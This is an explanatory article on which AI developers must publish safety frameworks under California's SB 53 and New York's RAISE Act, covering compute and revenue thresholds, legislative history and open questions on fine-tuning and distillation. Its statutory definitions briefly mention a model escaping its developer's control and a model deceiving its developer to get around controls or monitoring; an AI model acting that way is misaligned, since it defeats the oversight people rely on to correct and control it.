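# Which AI developers must publish safety frameworks: the compute and revenue thresholds in California and New York law

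## The duty to publish and the two tests that trigger it

California and New York each require the companies building the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish an account of how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its main duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

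The California and New York laws require only some AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Whether a developer must publish depends on how much computing went into its model and on its revenue in the previous year.

### What a frontier AI framework is

Both laws centre on a "frontier AI framework", or safety framework, which sets out the technical and organisational procedures a developer uses to assess and limit catastrophic risk. Both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that destroys or damages property worth over $1 billion. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would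 be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) opens with findings that explain why it requires safety frameworks. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing them voluntarily, but that not all of them disclosed enough, or disclosed it consistently enough, to protect the public. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) includes almost the same finding.

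*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, describes a dilemma for lawmakers: AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while late rules leave society exposed. The companies also hold much of the technical expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and gives public bodies a way to check. The approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group that Newsom convened. In a July 2025 analysis of an earlier draft of SB 53, California Assembly staff called it a light-touch approach that uses transparency as the means to safety.

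A framework must cover ten subjects, which the two states' laws describe in nearly identical words. Most of them are linked commitments. The developer defines thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. It explains how it assesses a model against those thresholds, what safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews the assessments and safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. For example, a developer might commit to testing every new model for its ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen, and to withholding any model that exceeds a stated level until certain safeguards are working. The other subjects include the use of outside assessors, security against theft of unreleased models, the response to incidents, and the risk that a model in internal use evades the developer's oversight.

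The developer chooses the thresholds and the tests. Gluck observes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. But a developer that breaks its own published framework breaks the law. That makes a published promise stronger than a voluntary one, though it also gives a cautious developer a reason to promise little. A developer must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

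### The two tests

A modern AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a computer runs the model on an enormous quantity of text or other data, measures how far its output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. These steps are mostly multiplication and addition, and the total number of arithmetic operations is the model's training compute, or "compute" for short. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a calculation on numbers that can have a fractional part. Both laws also count operations on whole numbers.

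Under both laws, an AI model counts as a foundation model if its training data are broad, its output is meant to be general, and it can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The model behind a general-purpose chatbot fits this definition, but a program that only forecasts electricity demand does not, however much computing went into it.

A developer must publish a safety framework only if it meets both a compute test and a revenue test. It meets the compute test if it has trained, or has started to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. It meets the revenue test if it and its affiliates (companies under common control with it) together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year.

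The statutes call a model above the compute threshold a frontier model, and whoever trains one a frontier developer. A frontier developer that also meets the revenue test is a large frontier developer. Revenue alone triggers no duty. A bank with billions in income that runs its customer service on another company's model has no duty under either law, because firms that only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains this exclusion for New York.

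Neither test depends on how a developer releases its model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. An open-weight developer that meets both tests owes the same framework as any other. But once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them or watch how people use them, so a commitment to monitor users or withdraw a faulty model has much less effect. Both laws require a framework to address weight security only for unreleased weights.

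### How much computing 10^26 operations is

The number 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros, or a hundred trillion trillion. It is easier to grasp as time on a machine. Suppose that a developer trains on Nvidia's H100, a chip for AI data centres, or on something of similar speed. Suppose also that each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is 400 trillion. This is a working assumption, set below the chip's rated peak because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for memory and for each other. The sum is then:

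10^26 operations ÷ (4 × 10^14 operations per second) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A single chip would need almost 8,000 years. A cluster of 10,000 chips would take about 290 days, and a cluster of 100,000 about 29 days. At half the assumed useful speed, the 10,000 chips would need about 580 days. Faster chips shorten the time but don't change the legal position, because both laws' compute thresholds are measured in operations, regardless of the number of days or chips.

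Both laws count the compute used in the original training and in any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) or reinforcement learning (training by reward) that the developer applies to the model. A developer can therefore cross the compute threshold after the first training run ends.

On the same assumptions, a university laboratory with 500 such chips would need about 16 years to reach 10^26, so in practice it could not cross the threshold. Each dollar in the hourly cost of a chip adds about $69 million to the cost of reaching 10^26. The compute test thus screens out developers without a great deal of capital or a generous supplier of chips, regardless of their revenue. However, a young company that spends investors' money on a frontier model and earns very little can meet the compute test without meeting the revenue test.

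### What each tier owes

The table lists the duties by tier. The California entries follow the full statute as copied in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies (*California SB 53*, 2025), and the New York entries follow the text of the final act.

| Duty | Frontier developer under the revenue line | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model | Basic facts about the model | Basic facts, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results |
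| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Same |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements | About catastrophic risk and its management | Also about compliance with its own framework |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
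| File a disclosure statement with the regulator and pay a share of its costs | No | New York only |

The duties in the middle column are light. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold must include seven things in its transparency report: its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A developer can supply all seven without disclosing whether it tested the model for dangerous abilities. The ban on misleading statements does not require that disclosure, because a developer that says nothing about catastrophic risk has not made a misleading statement about it.

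Developers in both tiers must report four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or injury, resulting either from unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, or from the developer losing control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no harm and occurs when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If any incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer in either state must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

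California also gives employees some protection at both tiers. A frontier developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for handling critical safety risks when they tell the state attorney general or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the act. Only a large frontier developer must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. New York's act has no such rules.

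The penalty clauses in both laws name only large frontier developers. In California the attorney general may seek up to $1 million per violation. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and departing from one's own framework. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold that fails to publish its transparency report breaks the law, but neither clause sets a fine for this. The fines are modest even for large developers. For a company just over the $500 million threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and it is a far smaller share for the biggest companies.

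New York also requires large frontier developers to register. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which lists their owners, offices and contact persons. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the regulator's expenses. The regulator is a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, and it opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). Covered companies have until 1 January 2027 to register.

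Because of the revenue threshold, one developer may have to publish how it guards against mass casualties while another with an equally capable model need only publish details such as the languages the model supports. California's legislature set the threshold to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged in the same findings that these companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and call for further legislation. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages these risks for years. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations, dated 18 November 2026 and not law, that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies.

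## How the two states arrived at the same thresholds

The threshold of 10^26 operations came from the federal government. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to Washington on any model they trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including how they protected its weights and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. Both thresholds were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce wrote technical conditions to replace them, and the order did not explain how its drafters had chosen them. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. By then state legislators had borrowed the larger figure, and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations" is still in the California and New York statutes.

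### SB 1047 pairs compute with cost

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in California in 2024. It covered a model only if the training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a July staff analysis of the bill that succeeded it. Neither condition depended on the developer's income, so a start-up that spent $150 million of its investors' money on one training run above 10^26 operations would have come under the bill alongside Google. The cost condition would have mattered more in later years, as cheaper computing let more developers afford 10^26 operations, because it would have kept models that cost less than $100 million to train outside the bill.

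The duties were much heavier than those in today's laws. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol before training began, build in the ability to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines would also have depended on training cost. When a model caused death, injury or property damage, the state could have sought up to 10 per cent of the cost of its training compute, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence. For a model that cost $100 million, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million, which New York's first bill later set as fixed maximums.

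Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as those the bill covered. He then convened an expert group to advise on AI policy. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended against relying on any single measure to decide coverage. It concluded that compute thresholds, if used at all, might work best as an inexpensive first filter for finding developers that deserved closer scrutiny. It also pointed to the European Union's AI Act, which by default treats a model trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, but lets the regulator also consider factors such as the size of the data set, the energy used in training, test results and the number of users.

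### SB 53 from July to September 2025

SB 53 began as a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and to plan a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. On 9 July 2025 Wiener announced he was adding transparency rules. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, said they would apply "only to a small number of well-resourced companies", but the draft had no revenue or cost test. It bound any "large developer", defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations.

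Wiener relied on compute to identify rich companies. According to the draft's findings, a threshold of 10^26 operations captured the current frontier and covered only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars on their models. Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection staff noted that the threshold was ten times higher than the European one and matched the one in SB 1047. The draft dropped the cost condition that SB 1047 had paired with the compute threshold.

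The committee heard the bill on 16 July, and Wiener agreed that a large developer would also need more than $100 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. Staff took this first revenue threshold from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and was one of the companies the bill was written to regulate. Anthropic had published its own proposal for transparency rules on 7 July. The amendments added the rule that later training counts towards the compute total. Judging by how the amended findings are relettered, the committee struck the finding that compute alone captured only highly resourced developers.

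Staff gave two reasons for the revenue test. It would spare smaller start-ups an undue burden, and it would respond to the expert group's view that compute was an imperfect basis for deciding coverage. The first reason holds, but the second is weaker because the doubts about compute concern models it might miss. Staff observed in the same analysis that more efficient training could reduce the compute needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. A developer has to meet both tests to be covered, so the revenue test can exclude small companies but cannot bring in a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

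The expert group had also cautioned against general thresholds based on the developer rather than the model. It expected them to miss small companies with influential models and to catch huge companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. California avoided the second problem by requiring developers to meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, but its law could still miss the small companies. Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted the group's caution to the committee in September.

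Wiener amended the bill again on 5 September. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the changes and describes them as narrowing the bill "to address opposition concerns". One change raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Staff did not explain why Wiener chose $500 million or name the opponents who had asked for a higher figure. The three trade associations, which still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, argued instead that it should focus on a model's risk and not on its developer's size.

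The September text also narrowed which models the rules cover. The July text used the compute test only to identify developers. Once a company had trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, its safety protocol had to deal with its foundation models in general, and if it left some out, it had to describe how it excluded them as posing no material catastrophic risk. The September text applies the test to each model, so a company's framework no longer has to cover its models below 10^26 operations or justify leaving them out.

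Staff also counted the lighter transparency report for frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue as a narrowing of the bill. Compared with the July amendments, this is only partly right. In July, only large developers had duties, so a developer that passed the compute test but earned less than $100 million had none. The September version required every frontier developer to publish a basic transparency report and to report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer with $50 million in revenue therefore gained duties, while one with $300 million lost the most demanding ones, including the duty to publish a safety framework.

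The September text also widened the revenue test by adding the revenue of the developer's affiliates. The July text had counted only the developer's own revenue, so a small AI laboratory inside a large corporate group could have fallen below the threshold.

Other changes, unrelated to the two tests, made the bill less strict for large developers. Wiener removed a requirement for annual independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. He also replaced the Attorney General's power to redefine coverage by regulation with yearly recommendations to the legislature. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September with the two thresholds from the September amendments.

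### New York's training-cost test

In June 2025, before SB 53 had a revenue test, both houses of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores. The text they passed is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), numbered S6953B in the Senate and A6453B in the Assembly. It was much closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. Like SB 1047, it prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass harm, and it measured developers by how much they spent on training.

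The bill used "frontier model" more broadly than today's laws do. A model could qualify in either of two ways:

- its training used more than 10^26 operations, and the compute for it cost more than $100 million; or
- its developer made it by knowledge distillation from a model of the first kind, and the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

The duties applied only to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

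The bill defined "compute cost" as the cost of the final training run, at the average published price of cloud computing in the United States when training began, as the developer reasonably assessed it. Because the definition used market prices, a developer that owned its chips or had negotiated a discount could not avoid coverage by citing its own lower costs. The definition excluded earlier experiments and failed runs, which can add a good deal to the real cost of a model. To check the result, an outsider would have needed to know which chips the developer used, for how long, and which published prices went into the average.

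The relation between the cost test and the compute test depended on the price of computing. On the assumptions used earlier, 10^26 operations take about 69 million hours on a single H100-class chip, so:

cost of 10^26 operations = 69 million chip-hours × price per chip-hour.

At $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, so any model that passed the compute test would also have passed the $100 million cost test. At $1 an hour, they cost about $69 million, and a developer would have had to use about 1.44 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. Models between those two compute levels would have passed the compute test but failed the cost test. The two tests coincide at about $1.44 an hour.

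That break-even price depends on how fast the chips run in practice. At half the assumed speed, training takes twice as many chip-hours and the break-even price falls to about 72 cents. At higher speeds, it rises. As the cost of each operation falls, a fixed dollar threshold corresponds to more computing, so New York's coverage would have shrunk over time without any vote in the legislature. A revenue threshold does not have this weakness, because cheaper training does not reduce a developer's revenue.

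### The distillation route

The second way to qualify covered distilled models, which any compute threshold can miss. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model to train a smaller one, typically by collecting the large model's answers to many prompts and training the small model to produce similar answers. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's bill defined distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities".

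The $5 million threshold could cover models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. At $2 a chip-hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million chip-hours, or about 3.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly one twenty-eighth of the compute threshold. The sponsors' first version, from March 2025, had no dollar minimum in this clause. Read literally, it would have classified any small model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too, if its abilities were similar.

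The $5 million threshold applies to the distilled model, because the bill refers to the compute cost "for such model produced by applying knowledge distillation". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes it the same way. Willkie (2025) describes distillation applied "to a frontier model with a compute cost that exceeds $5 million", which could mean that the threshold applies to the original model. That reading would make the condition pointless, since the original model must already have cost more than $100 million.

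The requirement to have spent $100 million in total narrowed the distillation route in practice. A company that had trained a model of the first kind met the requirement automatically, because that model alone had cost more than $100 million, so the distillation clause extended the law to the company's smaller models. A company that only distilled other companies' models would have had to train 13 of them before it had any duties, if each cost $8 million in compute.

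The clause also covered only models distilled from a model of the first kind, so a model distilled from another distilled model fell outside it. A company working from a competitor's outputs might not have known whether the clause applied, because it might not have known how much compute the competitor had used or what that compute cost.

### The December 2025 deal and the 2026 amendment

Governor Hochul had until the end of 2025 to act on the bill. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that she used a chapter amendment, which lets a governor negotiate changes with legislative leaders and the bill's sponsor. She signed the bill on 19 December with its cost tests intact, on the understanding that the legislature would replace them in the new year.

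According to the National Law Review, Hochul asked for the change to align New York with California and create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". California had enacted its revenue test less than three months earlier. A single set of definitions lets a developer that operates in both states decide once whether it is covered. New York's cost test had the weaknesses described above, but its repeal is not evidence that it was unworkable, because alignment would have justified the switch even if the test had worked perfectly.

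The role of industry pressure is harder to establish. The sponsors' announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), called the signing a win "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". It gives only the sponsors' account from that day and does not connect the lobbying to the new thresholds.

Gounardes introduced the chapter amendment, S8828, on 8 January 2026. According to the AI Law Wiki, the Senate passed it by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January and the Assembly followed on 11 March. Hochul signed it on 27 March. The Assembly version, A9449 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*), repeals the whole of the earlier article and replaces it. It also moves the start date from the ninetieth day after the bill became law to 1 January 2027. Ninety days from 19 December is 19 March, so going by the two texts, the cost-based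 version was in force for about a week before Hochul signed its replacement.

The table compares New York's old and new rules on who is covered.

| Rule | Bill passed in June 2025 | Chapter amendment signed in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | No rule on counting them | Count towards the total |
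| Money | Over $100 million in compute cost for the model, and over $100 million in total on frontier models | Over $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including affiliates |
| Distilled models | Covered if their own compute cost exceeds $5 million | No separate route |
| Developer that meets the compute test only | No duties | Basic transparency report and incident reports |
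| Universities | Accredited institutions exempt for academic research | Exemption limited to institutions in New York State, plus the Empire AI research consortium |
| Buyer of all rights in a frontier model | Takes over the developer's duties | No such rule |

Some early summaries of the deal mixed the old tests with the new one. Before the amendment passed, the National Law Review described the revenue test as an addition to the $100 million compute cost and the distillation clause. The text the legislature adopted contains neither the compute cost nor the distillation clause.

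Three hypothetical companies show how the switch changed developers' duties. The first is a start-up with $60 million in revenue that spends about $208 million, at $2 a chip-hour, to train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Under the June 2025 bill, it would have had every duty in the law, including a ban on deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Under the amendment, it has to submit only the basic report and incident reports.

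The second is a software company with $2 billion in revenue that trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations at $1 a chip-hour, for about $76 million. The old bill would not have covered it, but the new law requires it to publish a safety framework. The third company already has a frontier model and distils from it a small version that costs $8 million to train. The old bill would have required safeguards and a published protocol before the small version's release. The new law has no distillation clause, so the small version counts as a frontier model only if it passes the compute test itself.

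New York therefore dropped the part of its bill aimed at cheap copies of powerful models and stopped treating heavy spending on training as enough for full coverage. In return, it gained a rule that matches California's and light duties for frontier developers with little revenue. The amendment also added the registration requirement and the new office in the Department of Financial Services. MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) treated these additions as the amendment's main content.

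### Illinois adopts the same pair

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 with the same two thresholds and an audit requirement, which California had added to its own bill and then dropped. In July 2025, the California Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection argued that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves without independent oversight. It added an audit requirement to SB 53, but the September amendments removed it. The committee also described audits as arguably the most significant difference between SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, although the version of the RAISE Act that New York's two houses passed has no audit requirement. From the start of 2027, all three states will require a company that passes both thresholds to publish a safety framework.

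## How the tests apply to a developer

The compute test applies only to foundation models, and neither California's law nor New York's specifies how broad such a model's training data must be or how many tasks count as a wide range. A company that used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model only on protein sequences could argue that neither the data nor the output is general. If a court agreed, the company would have no obligations under either act, even if the model were more useful for making weapons than any chatbot.

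### Which operations count

Both acts count later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so a developer that improves its own model in stages must add up the compute from every stage. For example, a developer might use 7 × 10^25 operations to train the first version, then 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning for each of the next two, building each on the one before. The total is 9 × 10^25 operations for the second version, which is under the threshold, and 1.1 × 10^26 for the third, which is over it.

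Neither act mentions synthetic data, which one model generates for use in training another. Generating it can take a great deal of computing. A developer could argue that this computing does not count toward the threshold, because the acts list only training runs and modifications, and a model does not learn while it generates text. A regulator could respond that the total "shall include" the listed items, which does not rule out others. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for a training run and another 3 × 10^25 to generate the data would exceed the threshold only if the regulator's reading is correct.

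Reinforcement learning makes it harder to decide which computing counts towards the threshold, because it too consists largely of generation. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights towards the attempts that scored well. Generating those attempts is part of reinforcement learning, so the computing it uses presumably counts. If the developer instead saves the successful attempts to a file and trains on them a month later, it does much the same computing but has a better argument for leaving most of it out of the total.

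The case for counting discarded experiments is weaker. Developers try out designs in small runs and abandon large runs that go wrong, and none of that computing contributes to the released model's weights. The acts refer to "the original training run", in the singular, and to later changes to the resulting model. A run that crashes and resumes from a saved copy is different, because the operations before the saved copy did shape the final weights. Neither act addresses the operations lost between the saved copy and the crash.

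The acts also do not give a method for counting operations. A chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step, which engineers sometimes count as one operation and sometimes as two. A developer near the threshold could halve its total by counting each such step as one.

### Fine-tuning another company's model

The most disputed question is how the tests apply to a firm that further trains another developer's frontier model, usually an open-weight one. Suppose the original developer used 3 × 10^26 operations and the firm adds 10^24. The firm's added compute is only 1 per cent of the 10^26 threshold, but the model's total is about three times the threshold.

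Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, interprets California's act as adding the compute used for fine-tuning to the compute used for the original training run. The wording gives him some support, because the total must include the original training run and the clause does not require the same company to have done that run. On this reading, anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model becomes a frontier developer, and one with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework. Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and might technically qualify if it fine-tuned one for customer service.

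*More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay written while the bill was before the legislature, takes the opposite view, that a large company can stay outside the law by licensing a base model and customising it. The bill defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing to train it. The essay reads this as covering only that person. A reader commented that the bill contains no exemption for fine-tuners, quoted the clause on later training, and asked why the original run should not count.

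The disagreement arises because the acts define the model and the developer separately. The definition of a frontier model counts all the computing that went into the model, while the definition of a frontier developer concerns what one person used. A tuned copy could therefore be a frontier model even if the firm that tuned it is not a frontier developer. But the second definition measures the person's computing against the "technical specifications" in the first, which include the rule about adding the original run. A court could adopt either reading. The narrower reading, which counts only the firm's own computing, seems more natural because the broader one leaves the words about what the person has used with almost no effect. It also fits the California legislature's stated wish not to burden smaller companies behind the frontier.

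California had earlier tried to settle this with a numerical threshold in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. According to *SB 1047*, a 2024 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a model fine-tuned from a covered model would also have come under the bill if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. *Guide to SB 1047* describes a dollar threshold instead, under which the fine-tuner was responsible for a fine-tune costing $10 million or more and the original developer remained responsible for a cheaper one. At $2 per hour for an H100-class chip, and at the speed assumed earlier, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, while $10 million buys only about 7 × 10^24. SB 53 has neither threshold. Its drafters may have thought one unnecessary because only a person's own computing would count, or they may not have considered the question.

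Both readings cause problems. If the compute used to train the original model counts, a firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model may be unable to find out whether the law covers it, because developers of these models do not always publish their training compute. Curl notes that Alibaba did not publish it for Qwen, which leaves regulators just as uncertain. Curl warns that if the original compute does not count, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, could escape the law by fine-tuning open-weight models and offer products at or near the frontier with little oversight.

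In that second situation, it is possible that neither company has to report on the tuned model. The duty to report applies when a developer deploys a model, and the original developer does not deploy a stranger's version. For the same reason, *More on SB 53* seems to overstate the problem when it objects that the duty to report on a substantially modified model appears to make the original developer answer for changes by strangers it may not know about.

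Curl proposes counting the cumulative compute and limiting the category of frontier developer to companies with a substantial business in AI development. This would include Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He wants California's Department of Technology to make the change, but the department can only recommend one to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's new office can make rules implementing the state's act and could at least issue an interpretation.

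The point is unsettled, and law firms advise caution. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recommends that companies which fine-tune, retrain or otherwise materially modify frontier models assess whether this brings them within New York's law. Nelson Mullins's *Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* tells clients to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute. The question affects more than specialist AI companies. Thomson Reuters, an information company, developed its own family of foundation models by continual learning, which avoided the expense of training from scratch, according to its *Thomson Technical Report*.

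### Coverage from the first day of a run

Both laws cover a developer once it has "initiated the training" of a model and intends to use more than 10^26 operations, even if it has not finished or released a frontier model. Without the words about intention, the clause would have little effect, because the acts define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much computing, and no model meets that definition on the first day of training.

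Once a training run begins, a developer's status depends on how much compute it plans to use. Announcing a run or buying chips does not start the training, so neither makes a company a frontier developer. A company that starts a run planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations becomes a frontier developer immediately. One that plans to stop at 6 × 10^25 does not, but it becomes one if, after starting, it decides to continue past the threshold. A company that abandons a 2 × 10^26 run at or before the halfway point has not crossed the threshold and no longer intends to, so it presumably stops being a frontier developer, though the acts do not address that case directly.

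A company with enough revenue must have published a safety framework by the time it starts the training run, because AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the full act, contains no grace period for new entrants. The transparency report is due only when the developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than development or evaluation. *SB 53 FAQs*, an explanation of the mid-2025 draft, notes that a company could meet both tests without deploying a model. This is also true under the final definitions, so a company that keeps its frontier models for its own staff must still publish a framework.

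The definition covers a person who "has trained" a frontier model, no matter how long ago. Nelson Mullins advises that a developer remains subject to the act for that model even if its later computing falls below the threshold. The revenue test, by contrast, applies afresh each year.

### Whose revenue, and from which year

The revenue test uses gross revenue, meaning sales before costs, so a company losing billions can meet it. Neither act limits the figure to sales in the state, in the United States or from AI, so the plain reading is worldwide revenue from everything the group sells. *More on SB 53* cites a count by the NAICS Association, which compiles business data, of about 9,100 American companies with sales above $500 million in 2024. Almost none of them train frontier models, so the compute test excludes nearly all of them.

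The acts do not define gross revenue or refer to an accounting standard. Suppose a developer sells $600 million of access to its models through a cloud company that keeps a fifth of the price. The developer might report revenue of $600 million or $480 million, depending on which company its accountants treat as the seller. Interest might also count as revenue. A laboratory holding $15 billion of investors' money at 4 per cent interest would earn $600 million a year even with no customers. Companies outside finance do not normally count interest as revenue, but someone could argue that the acts include it.

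A developer must add its affiliates' revenue to its own. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory with $5 million in sales therefore exceeds the revenue threshold if its owner has $40 billion in revenue. So does a laboratory whose majority owner is an investment fund that also controls a supermarket chain with $3 billion in sales, even if the laboratory and the chain have no dealings with each other.

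Neither act defines control. A parent that owns all of a developer's shares controls it, but an investor with 30 per cent of the shares, two board seats and a contract to supply all the chips may or may not. The question matters most for young developers with rich backers, because a backer's revenue could determine whether the developer must publish a safety framework.

It is also unclear when a company must be an affiliate for its revenue to count. The natural reading is that a developer's current affiliates count, though someone could argue that the acts mean the affiliates it had in the year whose revenue is measured. On the natural reading, a laboratory bought in July 2027 by a conglomerate that earned billions in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer at once. A laboratory that the conglomerate sells in January no longer counts its former parent's revenue, even though the parent owned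 it throughout the year being measured.

Only revenue from the preceding calendar year counts, not run rate, which is recent monthly or quarterly revenue scaled up to a year. A company that starts selling in January and takes in $500 million by the end of February does not become a large frontier developer until the following January. A company whose revenue falls from $600 million one year to $400 million the next keeps the full duties through the second year.

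A company must therefore know its status on 1 January, before it has closed its books for December. This is easy for a company with about $700 million in sales. A company with between $495 million and $505 million may have to wait weeks for an answer, and New York's ban on operating without a current filing has no exception for this delay. It would be prudent for such a company to prepare as if it had passed the revenue threshold.

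### New York's own conditions

New York's act applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine summarises this as covering developers that make their models available in New York, but the wording is broader. If a company trains a model in Texas, offers it to no one outside the company, and lets its New York office use it, the model is operating partly in the state. Any online service available to New Yorkers is probably deployed there in part. Open-weight developers would find it especially hard to avoid the act, because someone in New York may run a copy and the clause does not specify who must operate the model.

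California's act has no such clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* concludes that the act may therefore apply to developers outside the state. But Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that a state law does not apply outside the state. A developer with staff or customers in California has little reason to rely on that presumption.

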